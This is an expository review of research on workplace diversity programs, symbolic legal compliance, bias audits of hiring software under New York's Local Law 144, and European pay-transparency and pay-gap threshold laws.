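Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, made the first systematic comparison of diversity programs. They used the same survey and EEO-1 reports as the study of compliance reviews, but dropped workplaces with missing dates or too few EEO-1 reports. This left 708 workplaces, with 16,265 yearly records from 1971 to 2002. They used a similar fixed-effects model to estimate how each group's odds of holding a management job changed while a program was in place, controlling for compliance reviews, lawsuits, the labor force and other personnel policies.

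Three of the seven programs were accountability structures, which make someone answerable for results: a written affirmative action plan, a diversity committee or task force, and full-time diversity staff. Diversity evaluations, which grade managers on their efforts to improve diversity, and diversity training were meant to reduce managers' bias. Networking and mentoring programs were meant to give women and minority employees the contacts that white men more often already have.

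The table gives the change in each group's odds of being in management, calculated from the paper's coefficients.

| Program | Workplaces with it by 2002 | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | 63% | +9% | n.s. | +4% |
| Diversity committee or task force | 19% | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | 11% | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training for managers | 39% | n.s. | −6% | n.s. |
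| Diversity evaluations of managers | 19% | +6% | n.s. | −8% |
| Networking programs | 19% | +8% | n.s. | −9% |
| Mentoring programs | 11% | n.s. | +24% | n.s. |

Diversity committees did best. In the average workplace that set one up, white women held an estimated 26.2 percent of management jobs instead of 23.0, Black women 1.8 percent instead of 1.4, and Black men 2.2 percent instead of 2.0. In a workplace with 100 managers, that is an average of about three more white women and less than one more Black manager.

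Diversity staff also helped all three groups. Affirmative action plans had no average effect for Black women because harm in manufacturing offset gains in services. Networking programs helped white women, while Black men lost ground. Kalev and colleagues point to interview research in which white employees came to resent Black colleagues who organized.

Their explanation for the success of accountability structures draws on Max Weber, who argued that an organization with a specialized goal should appoint specialists and give them authority to pursue it. Managers have production quotas and budgets to meet, so they neglect diversity when everyone shares responsibility for it and no one is assigned to it. An officer or committee with that assignment keeps checking the figures.

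White women did better with each additional diversity program, but Black women gained only at workplaces with three or more, and Black men did no better at workplaces with many programs than at those with none.

### Programs that needed someone in charge

Training, evaluations, networking and mentoring all worked better in workplaces that had an accountability structure, though each did so for only one group. The estimated effect of mentoring on Black women's odds was −4 percent without such a structure and +35 percent with one. For white women, the estimate rose from −6 to +7 percent for training and from −4 to +10 percent for evaluations. For Black men, the estimate for networking improved from −16 to −5 percent but stayed negative.

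Four of the twelve combinations of program and group showed significant improvement, and none showed significant deterioration. This supports the claim that accountability helps other programs, but in the remaining eight combinations any improvement was too small to detect.

Federal contracts made a similar difference to training. At firms without a contract, training lowered white women's odds by 9 percent and Black women's by 11 percent. At contractors, it raised white women's odds by 11 percent and Black men's by 9 percent. Kalev and colleagues attribute this to the contractor rules, which led firms to put someone in charge of compliance. The prospect of an inspection may also have made managers take the training more seriously.

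### Control and resistance

Dobbin, Schrage and Kalev (2015), in *Rage against the Iron Cage*, used the same survey again, this time covering 816 workplaces and including Hispanic and Asian American managers. They studied ordinary personnel rules that firms had adopted at least partly to prevent discrimination, and found that some of the most popular ones had the opposite effect.

Three of these rules limit managers' discretion. Job tests are supposed to stop managers from hiring friends over better candidates, performance ratings are supposed to do the same for promotions, and grievance procedures let employees challenge decisions. After firms introduced tests for management jobs, the odds of being in management fell by 5 to 10 percent for every disadvantaged group except Asian American men. After firms introduced grievance procedures, the odds fell by 4 to 11 percent for every one of these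 groups except Hispanic men. Performance ratings lowered white women's odds by 6 percent and had no significant effect on the other groups.

Rules that made openings and promotion paths visible did better. When firms required managers to post openings internally, the odds rose by 6 percent for white women and 7 percent for Hispanic women. Written job ladders, which set out who is eligible for each promotion, raised the odds by 8 to 10 percent for Black men and for Asian American men and women. Neither rule significantly hurt any disadvantaged group.

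Dobbin and colleagues attribute this difference to how managers react. People resent outside control over their work and try to get around it, so a manager who has to use a test may give it selectively or ignore the result. People also check their own judgment when they expect to explain it. A posted opening lets colleagues see who could have applied, and a diversity manager may ask why a qualified woman did not get an interview.

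Direct evidence supports both halves of this theory, though not from the 816 workplaces. In the 1950s, managers at the Swift meatpacking company told Black workers that they had failed a test and then promoted white workers who had not taken it. Dobbin and Kalev (2016), in *Why Diversity Programs Fail*, describe a West Coast food company whose new personnel director found much the same thing decades later. They also cite the sociologist Lauren Rivera, who sat in on hiring meetings at an elite firm and saw interviewers overlook a failed math test when the candidate was a white man. On accountability, teacher trainees in an Israeli experiment gave Bs to essays with Ashkenazic names and Ds to identical essays with Sephardic names. The gap disappeared when the researchers told trainees that they would have to discuss their grades with their peers.

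The theory predicts that scrutiny should reduce the harm from tests, and it did. At firms with neither a federal contract nor a diversity manager, job tests cut the shares of all seven disadvantaged groups by 10 to 17 percent. These losses disappeared among federal contractors, and at firms with a diversity manager they disappeared for every group except Black men and Black women. Performance ratings helped Black men, Black women and Hispanic women at firms with a diversity manager.

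This happened even at contractors that had not gone through a compliance review, which Dobbin and colleagues take as a sign that the possibility of inspection was enough. That is consistent with the finding that only actual reviews, not contractor status, moved people into management. The possibility of inspection seems to have kept managers from misusing tests, while actual reviews in the 1970s led firms to change more than their use of tests.

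Dobbin and colleagues inferred the resistance from the pattern of results and never observed it, which weakens their argument. Another possible explanation for the losses is that some groups score lower on tests. They reply that the losses were similar across groups whose average scores differ a great deal, and that white and Asian American women, who tend to score well, lost ground too. That is a good reply, but it is less convincing for grievance procedures, because a firm may set one up when its relations with minority employees are already getting worse, which would produce the same decline without any backlash. The survey also asked only whether a firm tested candidates for management, so it counts a carefully validated test the same as a crude one.

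The finding on job tests is directly relevant to hiring software, since a program that scores applicants is a kind of job test. If Dobbin and colleagues are right, the damage came mainly from managers using the tests selectively, which an audit of the test alone would not have caught.

### Mandatory and voluntary training

Training is the most popular diversity program that the federal government never required, and the most studied. In a 2016 article, Dobbin and Kalev compared mandatory and voluntary courses using data from 829 firms. Five years after firms made training mandatory for managers, the share of Black women in management had fallen by 9 percent and the shares of Asian American men and women by 4 to 5 percent. White women, Black men and Hispanic employees made no gains. Where training was voluntary, the shares of Black, Hispanic and Asian American men and of Asian American women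 rose by 9 to 13 percent.

The authors again attribute this to resistance to control. They cite a University of Toronto experiment in which reading a brochure against prejudice increased bias among white participants who felt pressure to agree with it and reduced bias among those who felt free to choose.

Voluntary courses also differ from mandatory ones in other ways. In *Retooling Career Systems to Fight Workplace Bias*, Kalev and Dobbin (2024) instead divide training by content, using data on more than 800 firms from 1971 to 2015 from their book *Getting to Diversity*. Courses on the law and how to avoid lawsuits lowered the share of Black women in management by 14 percent and of white women by 12 percent, with smaller losses for Black men and Asian Americans. Courses on working with people from different backgrounds raised the shares of Black, Hispanic and Asian American men by 8 to 14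 percent, but only if they left out the law.

The legal courses were usually mandatory and the others more often voluntary, so neither comparison shows whether compulsion or content causes the harm. The difference is also weak evidence of what would happen if a firm made its existing course optional, because employers that invite managers to a course on teamwork probably differ from those that have the legal department test them on the rules.

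Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who gets the training, and they generally find weak effects. Edward Chang and colleagues ran a large field experiment in 2019 and found, as Kalev and Dobbin summarize it, that training lowered measured bias in some groups but did not necessarily reduce discrimination. That same year, Patrick Forscher and colleagues combined 492 studies with nearly 90,000 participants. They found that training could slightly and briefly reduce implicit bias (the automatic associations people make between groups and traits), but did not reduce explicit bias or discriminatory behavior. Patricia Devine and Tory Ash's 2022 review of research on workplace training also found small effects or none.

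Roberson, King and Hebl (2020), in *Designing more effective practices for reducing workplace inequality*, are more positive about what training can do for individuals. One review they cite found that training affected knowledge and skills more than attitudes. An analysis of about 258 studies found that changes in attitudes and behavior tended to fade, and another, of about 39 studies, found larger effects from courses that lasted more than four hours, had a live instructor and included practice. Most of these studies measure what trainees think or know, which a firm can improve without changing whom it hires or promotes.

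Kalev and Dobbin found that some diversity programs worked, and they cite these in reply to opponents who use the evidence on training to argue for abolishing all of them. Recruiting aimed at women and minorities raised the share of managers from most disadvantaged groups by 4 to 11 percent, and formal mentoring raised Black women's share by 15 percent. These programs put managers in regular contact with people from other groups and gave them a reason to want those people to succeed. Self-managed teams and job rotation, which firms generally adopt for productivity, had smaller benefits for several groups.

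### One firm that opened up its pay decisions

Emilio Castilla, a management scholar at MIT, tested accountability differently, inside one large private company. *Accounting for the Gap* (2015) covers almost 9,000 employees before and after the company changed how it awarded merit raises.

Castilla first showed that women, Black and Hispanic employees and people born abroad got smaller raises at the company than white men born in the United States who had the same rating, job, work unit and manager. In the summer of 2004 he presented the results to nine senior people, including the chief executive, and suggested remedies. That November the company made particular people responsible for checking pay decisions and began giving managers more information about how raises were decided and distributed. Dobbin and Kalev report that the company posted each unit's average ratings and raises by race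 and gender.

The annual pay gap with U.S.-born white men narrowed by roughly 0.4 percent of salary for women and Black employees, 0.5 percent for Hispanic employees and 0.6 percent for people born abroad. The remaining gaps, of about 0.2 to 0.3 percent, were too small to distinguish from zero.

Castilla checked for other explanations. The distribution of ratings by group stayed about the same, so managers had not simply shifted their bias from raises to ratings. The result also held among the 3,193 employees who were there throughout and among the 88 percent of managers who stayed, so turnover did not explain it.

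However, the study had no comparison company, so anything else that changed at the company around 2004 could have contributed. The company also introduced accountability and transparency together, so the study cannot separate their effects. The study also takes ratings as given, so if a manager rated a woman unfairly low in both periods, her smaller raise counts as fair. Not every firm would have such a gap to close. *The diversity paradox* (2025) notes that some studies of raises find that women get less, some find no difference and others find that women get more.

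Still, Castilla's study has an advantage over the surveys because it compares raise decisions for people with the same rating in the same job. The surveys track a firm's share of women managers, which can change for many reasons.

### Did the programs cause the gains?

Firms choose their diversity programs, so a chief executive who appoints a diversity committee might have promoted more women without one. Fixed effects do not remove this bias if the chief executive is new, because they control only for differences between firms that stay constant over time.

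Kalev and colleagues ran a form of placebo test by adding indicators for two and three years before each program began. Most of the indicators showed no effect, and the estimates for the programs barely changed. The results were similar when they left out firms that never adopted the program. Early adopters, which one would expect to be the most committed, benefited no more than late adopters.

The 2015 paper's test for earlier trends was less reassuring because, for several combinations of rule and group, the makeup of management was already changing in the three years before the firm adopted the rule. Dobbin and colleagues consider the overall pattern robust, and it probably is, but some of the changes attributed to individual rules may have begun before the rules did.

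Another criticism is that fixed-effects models can mislead when researchers assume the wrong delay between cause and effect, as the methodologists Vaisey and Miles have warned. Dobbin and colleagues reply that the assumed delay matters little because the programs they study are either present or absent and they average over many years before and after adoption. They tried delays of zero, one and two years and got the same pattern.

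Earlier studies of accountability structures were less favorable. Among 89 California state agencies, those with affirmative action programs desegregated jobs more slowly, though they may have had less segregation left to remove. Lauren Edelman and Stephen Petterson found that equal opportunity departments increased diversity only by leading firms to recruit more widely. Kalev and colleagues found a benefit from diversity staff even after controlling for recruitment programs. They may have understated that benefit, because the control leaves out any gains the staff made through recruitment.

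The best results come from a small number of firms. About 135 of the 708 workplaces had a committee by 2002, for about six years on average, and only about 78 had full-time diversity staff. The 2006 and 2015 papers also rely on the same interviews. Roberson and colleagues, who are not part of this research team, agree that dedicated people and committees seem to work better than leaving diversity goals to managers, but they cite those two papers for much of their case. Castilla's study is therefore more important than its single firm would suggest.

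As in the studies of reviews, the outcome measured is the makeup of management, mostly at the lower levels, which is only indirect evidence of whether decisions became fairer. Committees were rare in the 1970s, so the evidence on them comes mainly from the 1990s, when employers faced the threat of federal enforcement and courts generally approved of such programs.

Committees and diversity staff probably made some difference, and compulsory training on its own probably made none or did harm. The exact percentages are much less certain than the ranking.

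### Who answers for the results

An accountability structure has to make particular people responsible. Under the contractor rules, a firm put one staff member in charge of its affirmative action plan and had to give that person "authority, resources, support of and access to top management". Other firms hired a full-time diversity manager. Task forces used existing employees. The chief executive typically invited department heads to volunteer and added members from underrepresented groups.

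Affirmative action officers, task forces and diversity managers worked with different information. Once a year, the affirmative action officer compared the firm's workforce with the available labor pool and wrote goals. Task forces met every quarter or two and reviewed figures for the company, each business unit and each department to find where the problem lay, such as in recruitment or at a particular step on the career ladder. Diversity managers looked at individual decisions as they came up. One at a Massachusetts electronics firm described asking managers, "why this person, why not that person?"

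Local Law 144 does not require an employer to make anyone responsible for explaining a low impact ratio to the chief executive or to the managers who use the tool.

The task forces were powerful largely because they included department heads, who took solutions back to their own departments and could see whether colleagues went along with them. Mike Cook, then chief executive of the accounting firm Deloitte, set up a task force in 1992 because women were leaving long before they could become partners. Each office tracked the careers of its women and set its own goals, and an outside council published progress reports every year. Partners began to ask office heads why things were not changing faster. Within eight years, women were leaving at the same rate as men, and their share of partners had risen from 5 to 14 percent.

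After Coca-Cola settled a race discrimination suit for $193 million in 2000, a court-appointed outside task force guided its executives as they set measurable goals, recruited more widely and mentored employees. The Black share of salaried employees rose from 19.7 to 23 percent between 2000 and 2006. Dobbin and Kalev selected both cases as success stories, with no comparison firms, so the cases are better evidence of how such a task force operates than of how much it achieves.

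## How compliance can become symbolic

Employers kept sending managers to compulsory diversity training for decades, although nobody had shown that it moved women or minorities into better jobs. The best-known explanation comes from Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and legal scholar at Berkeley, who argued that such measures last because they satisfy courts. She used the term "legal endogeneity" for the process by which the people a law regulates come to define its meaning. As a result, judges end up holding employers to standards that employers and their advisers wrote.

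Edelman (2016) set out the full theory in her book *Working Law*. First, a legislature passes a vague law. Lawyers and personnel specialists then tell employers that the legal risk is serious and offer procedures to reduce it. Employers copy the procedures from one another, and managers come to treat discrimination as a management problem. Finally, judges accept the procedures as proof that an employer obeyed the law. Compliance is symbolic if the procedures don't change who gets hired or promoted.

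### From a vague law to standard procedures

The Civil Rights Act banned discrimination in employment without clearly defining it. Edelman's 1992 article on how employers responded to the act starts from this ambiguity, according to *Organizations and Law*, from the management research podcast Talking About Organizations. She argued that employers could shape the law because it was ambiguous, regulated procedures more than results, and was weakly enforced. Federal contractors had already faced the same uncertainty over Kennedy's "affirmative action" order, and a group of them formed a semi-public body, Plans for Progress, to work out what it meant.

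For the 1992 article, Edelman surveyed 346 organizations and modeled when they created equal-opportunity offices and rules. Measures that visibly signaled effort became accepted and then spread. Compliance reviews and EEOC investigations sped this up, and many of the measures began in federal workplaces before private firms adopted them. This is good evidence that employers copied one another, but a study of adoption dates cannot show whether the offices did anything.

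Personnel specialists did much to spread equal-opportunity programs. *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, Dobbin's 2018 review of Edelman's *Working Law*, describes her finding that they exaggerated the legal danger when advising executives who knew little about the law. *Are Diversity Programs Merely Ceremonial?* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2017) reports that the personnel profession grew tenfold between 1960 and 2000, while the labor force grew threefold. When the Reagan administration threatened to end affirmative action, personnel specialists relabeled their equal-opportunity programs "diversity management" and promoted them as good for business. Firms with personnel departments, diversity staff or outside consultants were more likely than similar firms to adopt new programs.

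Managers then came to assume that a practice must work if it was common among leading companies. Dobbin and Kalev give the example of unconscious bias training, which other firms adopted because Google and Facebook had it, even though both companies had very few women and minorities in management and technical jobs.

Managers also changed what the law seemed to be about. Edelman and two colleagues showed in 2001 that writing on diversity management widened "diversity" to include things like styles of dress, and recast racism and sexism as personality conflicts or poor communication. If an employee complains that her supervisor passes over Black women, her personnel office then sees a difficult relationship between the two of them. The office can resolve that with a meeting or a transfer, without asking whom the supervisor promotes.

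### How judges came to accept the procedures

The best evidence for the theory comes from studies of judges. Edelman and four colleagues published the first, *When Organizations Rule*, in 2011. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same data to test whether judges' acceptance of procedures was linked to who won.

The researchers searched a legal database for federal district and appeals court opinions under Title VII and four other civil rights statutes. They sorted the opinions by date and took every fiftieth, which gave them 1,024 from 1965 to 1999. Law students, each with at least 100 hours of training, recorded how the judges treated 45 kinds of workplace structure, such as antidiscrimination policies, employee handbooks and grievance procedures.

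The researchers counted a judge as deferring if the opinion used a structure as evidence against discrimination without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it was not. In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a New York case from 2000, the company's harassment policy required the plaintiff to report first to her supervisor, who was the man she accused, and did not protect her against retaliation. The court ruled for the company because "any reasonable policy will do." In a 1986 Mississippi case, the judge did not defer. A power company said that its rule against employing relatives had prevented it from promoting a woman whose husband worked there. The judge checked how the rule had been applied, found that the company had often ignored it for men, and ruled for her.

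District court judges deferred in 20 to 30 percent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 percent by 1999. Appeals courts showed no deference in the sample before 1980 but deferred in almost 30 percent of cases by the mid-1990s. These figures are probably low because the count of deferential opinions excludes any in which the judge examined a procedure even minimally.

Plaintiffs won at least part of their case in 43 percent of the opinions, but they won less often when judges deferred to an employer's structures. Krieger and colleagues' coefficients imply that a plaintiff who otherwise had a 43 percent chance would have about a 20 percent chance if the judge deferred to one structure, and about a 19 percent chance if the judge examined the structure and found it adequate. An employer therefore benefited nearly as much from a procedure the judge never examined as from one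 the judge found adequate.

Judges who have already decided for the employer may cite its procedures to support the ruling. Krieger and colleagues cannot rule this out, but several results suggest that it isn't the full explanation. The link held when they compared opinions by the same judge. It was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to side with employees. It also held in 450 opinions on employers' requests to win intentional-discrimination claims without a trial, even though judges deciding such requests are not allowed to draw inferences against the employee.

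The researchers controlled for the plaintiff, the court and the legal claims, but not for the employer. Large companies are more likely to have formal procedures and can afford better lawyers, so part of the link may reflect the company's resources. The researchers also did not test whether the procedures that judges accepted worked. Their findings are strong evidence that judges often accepted procedures without checking them, but weaker evidence that this decided the cases.

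Written opinions also leave out disputes that never reached a judge. Dobbin reports that, in Edelman's data, plaintiffs' own lawyers advised clients to drop suits when the employer pointed to its diversity programs. The public may be as easy to reassure. In experiments by Cheryl Kaiser and colleagues (2013), white and male participants considered companies with diversity programs fair to women and minorities, even after reading facts showing that the companies had treated those groups worse.

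### Did employers know the procedures were empty?

Edelman's theory suggests that executives knowingly choose procedures for show. Dobbin and Kalev object that executives could not have known which procedures were ineffective, because for decades nobody had tested them. People who sincerely wanted change also chose ineffective procedures. Women executives encouraged their firms to adopt task forces, which work, but also equal-opportunity advertisements and diversity training, which don't, and they did not help to spread mentoring. Federal lawyers who negotiated settlements for victims of discrimination also asked for ineffective programs.

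Because of the same ignorance, an executive who wanted only a symbolic program could also pick one that worked. In 1999, Edelman and Stephen Petterson described diversity managers and task forces as largely symbolic, but both later proved to be among the most effective programs. Even their study found some indirect benefit, through wider recruiting. Dobbin calls the evidence in *Working Law* overwhelming but also accepts that symbolic measures sometimes create opportunities. He says employers keep them because they help in court.

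In *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay for a 2019 *Law & Social Inquiry* symposium on the book, the legal scholar Catherine Albiston asks when symbolic structures might be effective and whether legal reform can limit endogeneity. Part of the answer comes from research on diversity programs, which found that similar-looking programs did better where an inspector might visit or where someone inside the firm had the job of questioning managers' decisions. Krieger and colleagues make a similar exception for structures with concrete goals that a firm is accountable for meeting, such as OFCCP agreements with hiring timetables. Leonard's older study supports their view of the goals but not of the agreements.

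The difference between Edelman's account and Dobbin and Kalev's affects what lawmakers should do. If employers knowingly adopt empty procedures, lawmakers should respond with inspections and penalties. If employers cannot tell which procedures are empty, a well-meaning employer may buy a useless bias audit and believe it has dealt with the problem. In that case, penalties for skipping the audit will not help, and somebody has to measure whether audits change who gets hired.

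### What the theory predicts for bias audits

Another symposium essay, *Let's Talk* (2019), which applies the book to financial regulation, lists three factors that Edelman links to symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and legal intermediaries such as lawyers and consultants. New York's Local Law 144 is ambiguous about which tools it covers, and its auditors are legal intermediaries. The law has a clear outcome measure, the impact ratio, but does not require any particular value. Edelman's theory therefore fits the law imperfectly, and its predictions could be wrong.

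| Step in the theory | Prediction for bias audits | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The law is vague | Employers decide that the law does not cover their software | Most employers that score applicants with software publish audits |
| Professionals sell procedures | Auditors sell reassurance | Auditors regularly report bad results and still find clients |
| Employers copy one another, and managers redefine the problem | The cheapest acceptable audit becomes the standard one | Many audits go beyond the required ratios, for example by checking whether scores predict job performance |
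| Judges defer | A completed audit protects the employer in court, whatever it found | Judges read the ratios and count low ones against the employer |

The employer is the first to decide whether its tool influences hiring enough for Local Law 144 to cover it. A company whose recruiters see a score next to each résumé can conclude that the score has too little influence for the law to apply. Few large employers could argue that Title VII did not apply to them, so they had to produce something that looked like compliance. Under the New York law, the cheapest response is to skip the audit and keep a lawyer's memo explaining why the law doesn't apply. In *Null Compliance* (2024), students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, though some of the others may not have used such software.

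Auditors have the same reason as the personnel specialists to exaggerate the risk of going without their services. They also have a reason to report results that the employer or vendor will like, since that client pays them and can hire someone else next year. Something similar happened after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Dobbin recounts that Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to hold executives to account, and corporations responded with standardized ethics codes, written by consultants, that had no force.

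Personnel specialists worked inside firms, and many campaigned for more than the law required. The number of firms offering maternity leave nearly tripled between 1969 and 1978, largely because women in personnel departments argued for it. Congress did not require such leave until 1993. An independent auditor, by contrast, leaves when the report is done. A bias audit law therefore creates an industry with a reason to sell procedures, but it may not put anyone inside the firm who will push for better ones.

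The prediction about cheap audits follows from the city's minimum requirements. An auditor may go beyond the required ratios, but a fuller audit costs more and could find something the employer would have to explain. A vendor that arranges an audit of its tool has the same incentive to do only the minimum. Once most published audits contain only the required ratios, an employer that does no more is following normal practice. Managers may also come to see bias as a number for the vendor to adjust, and stop asking whether the job requires what the tool measures.

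The prediction that courts will defer to audits will take longest to test. Appeals courts in the sample did not begin deferring until after 1980, more than fifteen years after Congress passed Title VII, and New York has enforced its law only since 2023. The prediction is also more likely to hold for claims of intentional discrimination than for claims of disparate impact. *When Organizations Rule* found that judges deferred most when plaintiffs lacked clout and when the legal theory required a ruling on something unobservable, such as an employer's intent. About 85 percent of the sampled opinions involved intentional discrimination and only 13 percent disparate impact. An employer accused of intentional bias could offer its audit as a sign of good faith, much as earlier employers offered their grievance procedures. In a disparate impact case, an audit that reported a ratio of 0.6 could hurt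 the employer by giving the plaintiff the kind of evidence the claim needs. A statute that made a completed audit a defense would protect employers without their having to wait for judges to defer.

### Legal scholars on AI audits

Andrew Selbst, a law professor at UCLA, applied research on organizations to AI regulation in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). Under the laws he examines, a company would have to assess a system's possible harms before using it and document the assessment. One of his main examples is a discriminatory hiring algorithm. These assessments depend on knowledge that only the system's developers have, so companies would have wide discretion over what they report. Selbst expects companies' wish to avoid liability, among other motives, to weaken their early thinking about harm.

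Selbst still supports the assessments because regulators would learn how companies build these systems even from incomplete records. This is a good reply to Edelman's theory. Regulators can learn very little about how managers choose people from a personnel office's equal-opportunity policy, while a published impact ratio is at least a fact about a tool. But the reply depends on companies producing records, which they won't do if they decide that the law doesn't cover them.

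The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that audits without clear standards can give false assurance that a company is obeying the law and so cover up practices that may be illegal. It asks lawmakers to specify who audits, what they examine and for what purpose. New York's law answers these questions at least in part, but that was evidently not enough. *Auditing Work* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime.

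Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) are less pessimistic. They accept that accountability weakens along the chain of companies that build, sell and check AI systems, but they do not conclude that the laws will fail, because legislation now recognizes particular actors as responsible for audits. Disputes over what an audit should involve are moving from politics and research into law. Edelman's theory suggests a less hopeful reading of this change. Disputes over equal opportunity also moved into law after 1964, and employers then had a great deal of influence over how those disputes were settled.

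In a similar, older debate among employment lawyers, Susan Sturm and Orly Lobel favored "new governance", in which courts and agencies, instead of punishing each violation, encourage employers to design their own systems for preventing discrimination. Krieger and colleagues reply that this works only if courts can distinguish real compliance from cosmetic compliance, and their data suggest that courts often don't try. They advise agencies not to recommend formal policies without concrete measures of whether the policies have any effect.

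Farley and Lansang (2025) are the most optimistic. In *AI Auditing*, published by a Harvard law journal, they want governments to require AI audits and expect a "virtuous cycle" in which public appreciation of audits grows as the requirements expand. Their audits would cover a system's data, its model and how people use it, much more than New York requires. Professional auditors would follow established standards under government oversight.

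That would remove much of the vagueness that Edelman's chain depends on. It would also make the results depend on whether the oversight lasts, and in the contractor program it did not last.

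## Publishing results and setting targets

New York's Local Law 144 relies on publication instead of inspection, so any pressure to improve an impact ratio has to come from applicants, reporters or the employer's own staff. Several European countries have tried the same approach with pay. Most of their laws apply only above a certain number of employees, which helps researchers because firms just above the cutoff are otherwise much like firms just below it. If the pay gap narrows only at the firms above the cutoff after the law takes effect, the law is probably the cause.

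### Publishing pay gaps

Since 2018, employers in Great Britain with at least 250 employees have had to publish their gender pay gap every year, on their own website and on a government site that lists every employer's figures. The gap is the difference between men's and women's hourly pay as a percentage of men's, with no adjustment for the jobs they do. Employers must also publish gaps in bonuses and the share of women in each quarter of their pay scale. The rules cover about 10,500 employers, which account for 40 percent of UK employment. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can seek court orders and unlimited fines against employers that do not publish. The British rules are the closest match to New York's because an employer with a large gap faces no penalty and has no duty to reduce it.

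To measure their effect, Blundell, Duchini and colleagues (2024), in *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality*, used an official survey of 1 percent of UK workers to follow people at firms with 200 to 300 employees from 2013 to 2021. They sorted firms by their size in 2015, before firms could have shrunk to avoid the rules. Their estimate is a difference between two differences:

effect on the gap = (women's pay growth − men's pay growth at firms above the cutoff) − (women's pay growth − men's pay growth at firms below it)

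The pay gap between women and men narrowed by 3 percentage points. It had been 16 percent of men's pay at the larger firms, so the law closed about 19 percent of it (3 ÷ 16).

The gap narrowed because men's pay grew more slowly. Men's real pay ended up 2.9 percent lower than at the smaller firms, while women's pay showed no measurable change. Men did not take pay cuts, but they seem to have received smaller bonuses and, in 2019, fewer promotions. Blundell and colleagues cannot rule out that firms on both sides of the cutoff raised women's pay to compete for the same workers, which would hide a gain.

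The estimate is reasonably solid for people who stayed at the same firm. Placebo tests at other firm sizes found no effect, and the slowdown in men's pay appeared in every version of the test. The effect on the gap lost statistical significance in a few versions, such as when the sample included firms with 150 to 350 employees. It also became smaller and insignificant when Blundell and colleagues included people who joined or left a firm. The average gap in median pay that firms publish was 12 percent in the first year and has stayed at 12 to 13 percent since.

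Since 2006, Denmark has required firms with about 35 or more employees to give pay statistics by sex to their employees' representatives, but not to publish them. *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* (Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues, 2022) compared firms on either side of the cutoff before and after the law and found that it had reduced the pay gap by 2 percentage points, or 13 percent. As in Britain, the main reason was slower growth in men's pay, and firms' total wage bills fell.

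Austria's 2011 law had no such effect. It required firms to give their staff a pay report every two years, starting with firms that had more than 1,000 employees and eventually covering those with 150. In *Does Pay Transparency Affect the Gender Wage Gap?*, Gulyas, Seitz and Sinha (2021) found no change in men's or women's wages. Their estimate is precise enough to rule out the pay gap narrowing by more than 0.4 percentage points.

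Blundell and colleagues think some of these laws worked because of publicity. They matched firms' pay gaps to YouGov surveys of what women and employees thought of 1,342 companies and brands. Firms with larger gaps ranked worse, but only by nine or ten places. Firms that had spent heavily on advertising before the law seem to have closed up to 34 percent of their gap, while those that had spent little closed none of it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Similarly, Elizabeth Lyons and Laurina Zhang found that the more visible and highly ranked Canadian universities responded most strongly to the publication of salaries, according to Lab Manager's *Salary Transparency with Low Monitoring Costs Helps Close the Gender Pay Gap*.

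Publicity cannot be the whole explanation, because Danish firms reduced their gaps without publishing anything. Publicity probably affects companies that customers have heard of, but a 260-person parts supplier has less to fear from appearing on a newspaper's list of the worst gaps.

### Setting a threshold

Switzerland gave firms a pass mark. In 2006 the government introduced Logib, a free tool based on Excel that estimates how much less a firm pays women than men with similar qualifications in similar jobs. It fits this equation to the firm's payroll:

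ln(wage) = β₀ + β₁ education + β₂ experience + β₃ experience² + β₄ years at the firm + β₅ rank + β₆ job difficulty + β₇ female + error

The coefficient β₇ is the unexplained gap. If it is −0.06, women earn about 6 percent less than men who match them on every other variable in the equation. The government asked firms with 50 or more employees to use the tool and spot-checked some firms with public contracts. A firm whose gap was significantly above 5 percent could lose its contracts.

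*Can Policy Directly Reduce the Unexplained Gender Wage Gap?* (Vaccaro, 2017) compares firms just above and just below 50 employees, before and after 2006. The average unexplained gap fell by 3.5 percentage points more at the larger firms than at the smaller ones. Two other versions of the estimate were 5.4 and 5.6 points. The effect is surprisingly large, since the government checked only 43 firms between 2003 and 2014 and penalized none of them. Vaccaro found no sign that employers had reclassified jobs to pass. But she could not separate the effect of the tool from that of possible inspection, and her results depend on curves fitted to firms with up to 100 employees. They are less secure than the British and Danish estimates.

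The Swiss threshold was very easy to meet. The consultants Gajta, Liechti and colleagues (2023) report in *Summary of the basics of the tolerance threshold in equal pay analyses* that only 3.3 percent of the organizations checked since 2019 exceeded it. About 61 percent had no significant gap, so about 36 percent had one and still passed.

Part of the reason was a second statistical test. A firm failed only if its gap exceeded 5 percent by more than the margin of error. If the tool put a firm's gap at 8 percent, with a margin of error of 4 points either way, the firm passed because the true gap could have been as low as 4 percent. According to the Federal Office for Gender Equality's *Adjustment of the tolerance threshold in 2024* (2024), inspectors often could not act on gaps of up to 10 percent. The office dropped the second test, kept the 5 percent limit for contractors and set an optional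 target of 2.5 percent for everyone else.

Since July 2020, Swiss companies with 100 or more employees have also had to analyze their pay, whether or not they have public contracts. They must share the result with their staff but do not have to make it public, and Swissinfo reports that they face no sanction for a pay gap.

France combined a public score with a threshold and a penalty, and the first evaluation found no effect. Private firms with 50 or more employees have had to calculate a score out of 100 since 2019. The pay gap between men and women of similar age in similar jobs counts for up to 40 points, raises and promotions for 35, raises for women returning from maternity leave for 15, and the number of women among the ten highest earners for 10. A firm that scores below 75 has three years to improve before it risks a fine.

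*Évaluation de l'Index de l'égalité professionnelle* (Breda, Ducoulombier and colleagues, 2023) uses payroll records for the whole French private sector to compare firms with slightly more and slightly fewer than 50 employees. Six measures of inequality followed parallel trends in the two groups from 2010 to 2020. The data are detailed enough to rule out a fall in the pay gap of more than half a percentage point.

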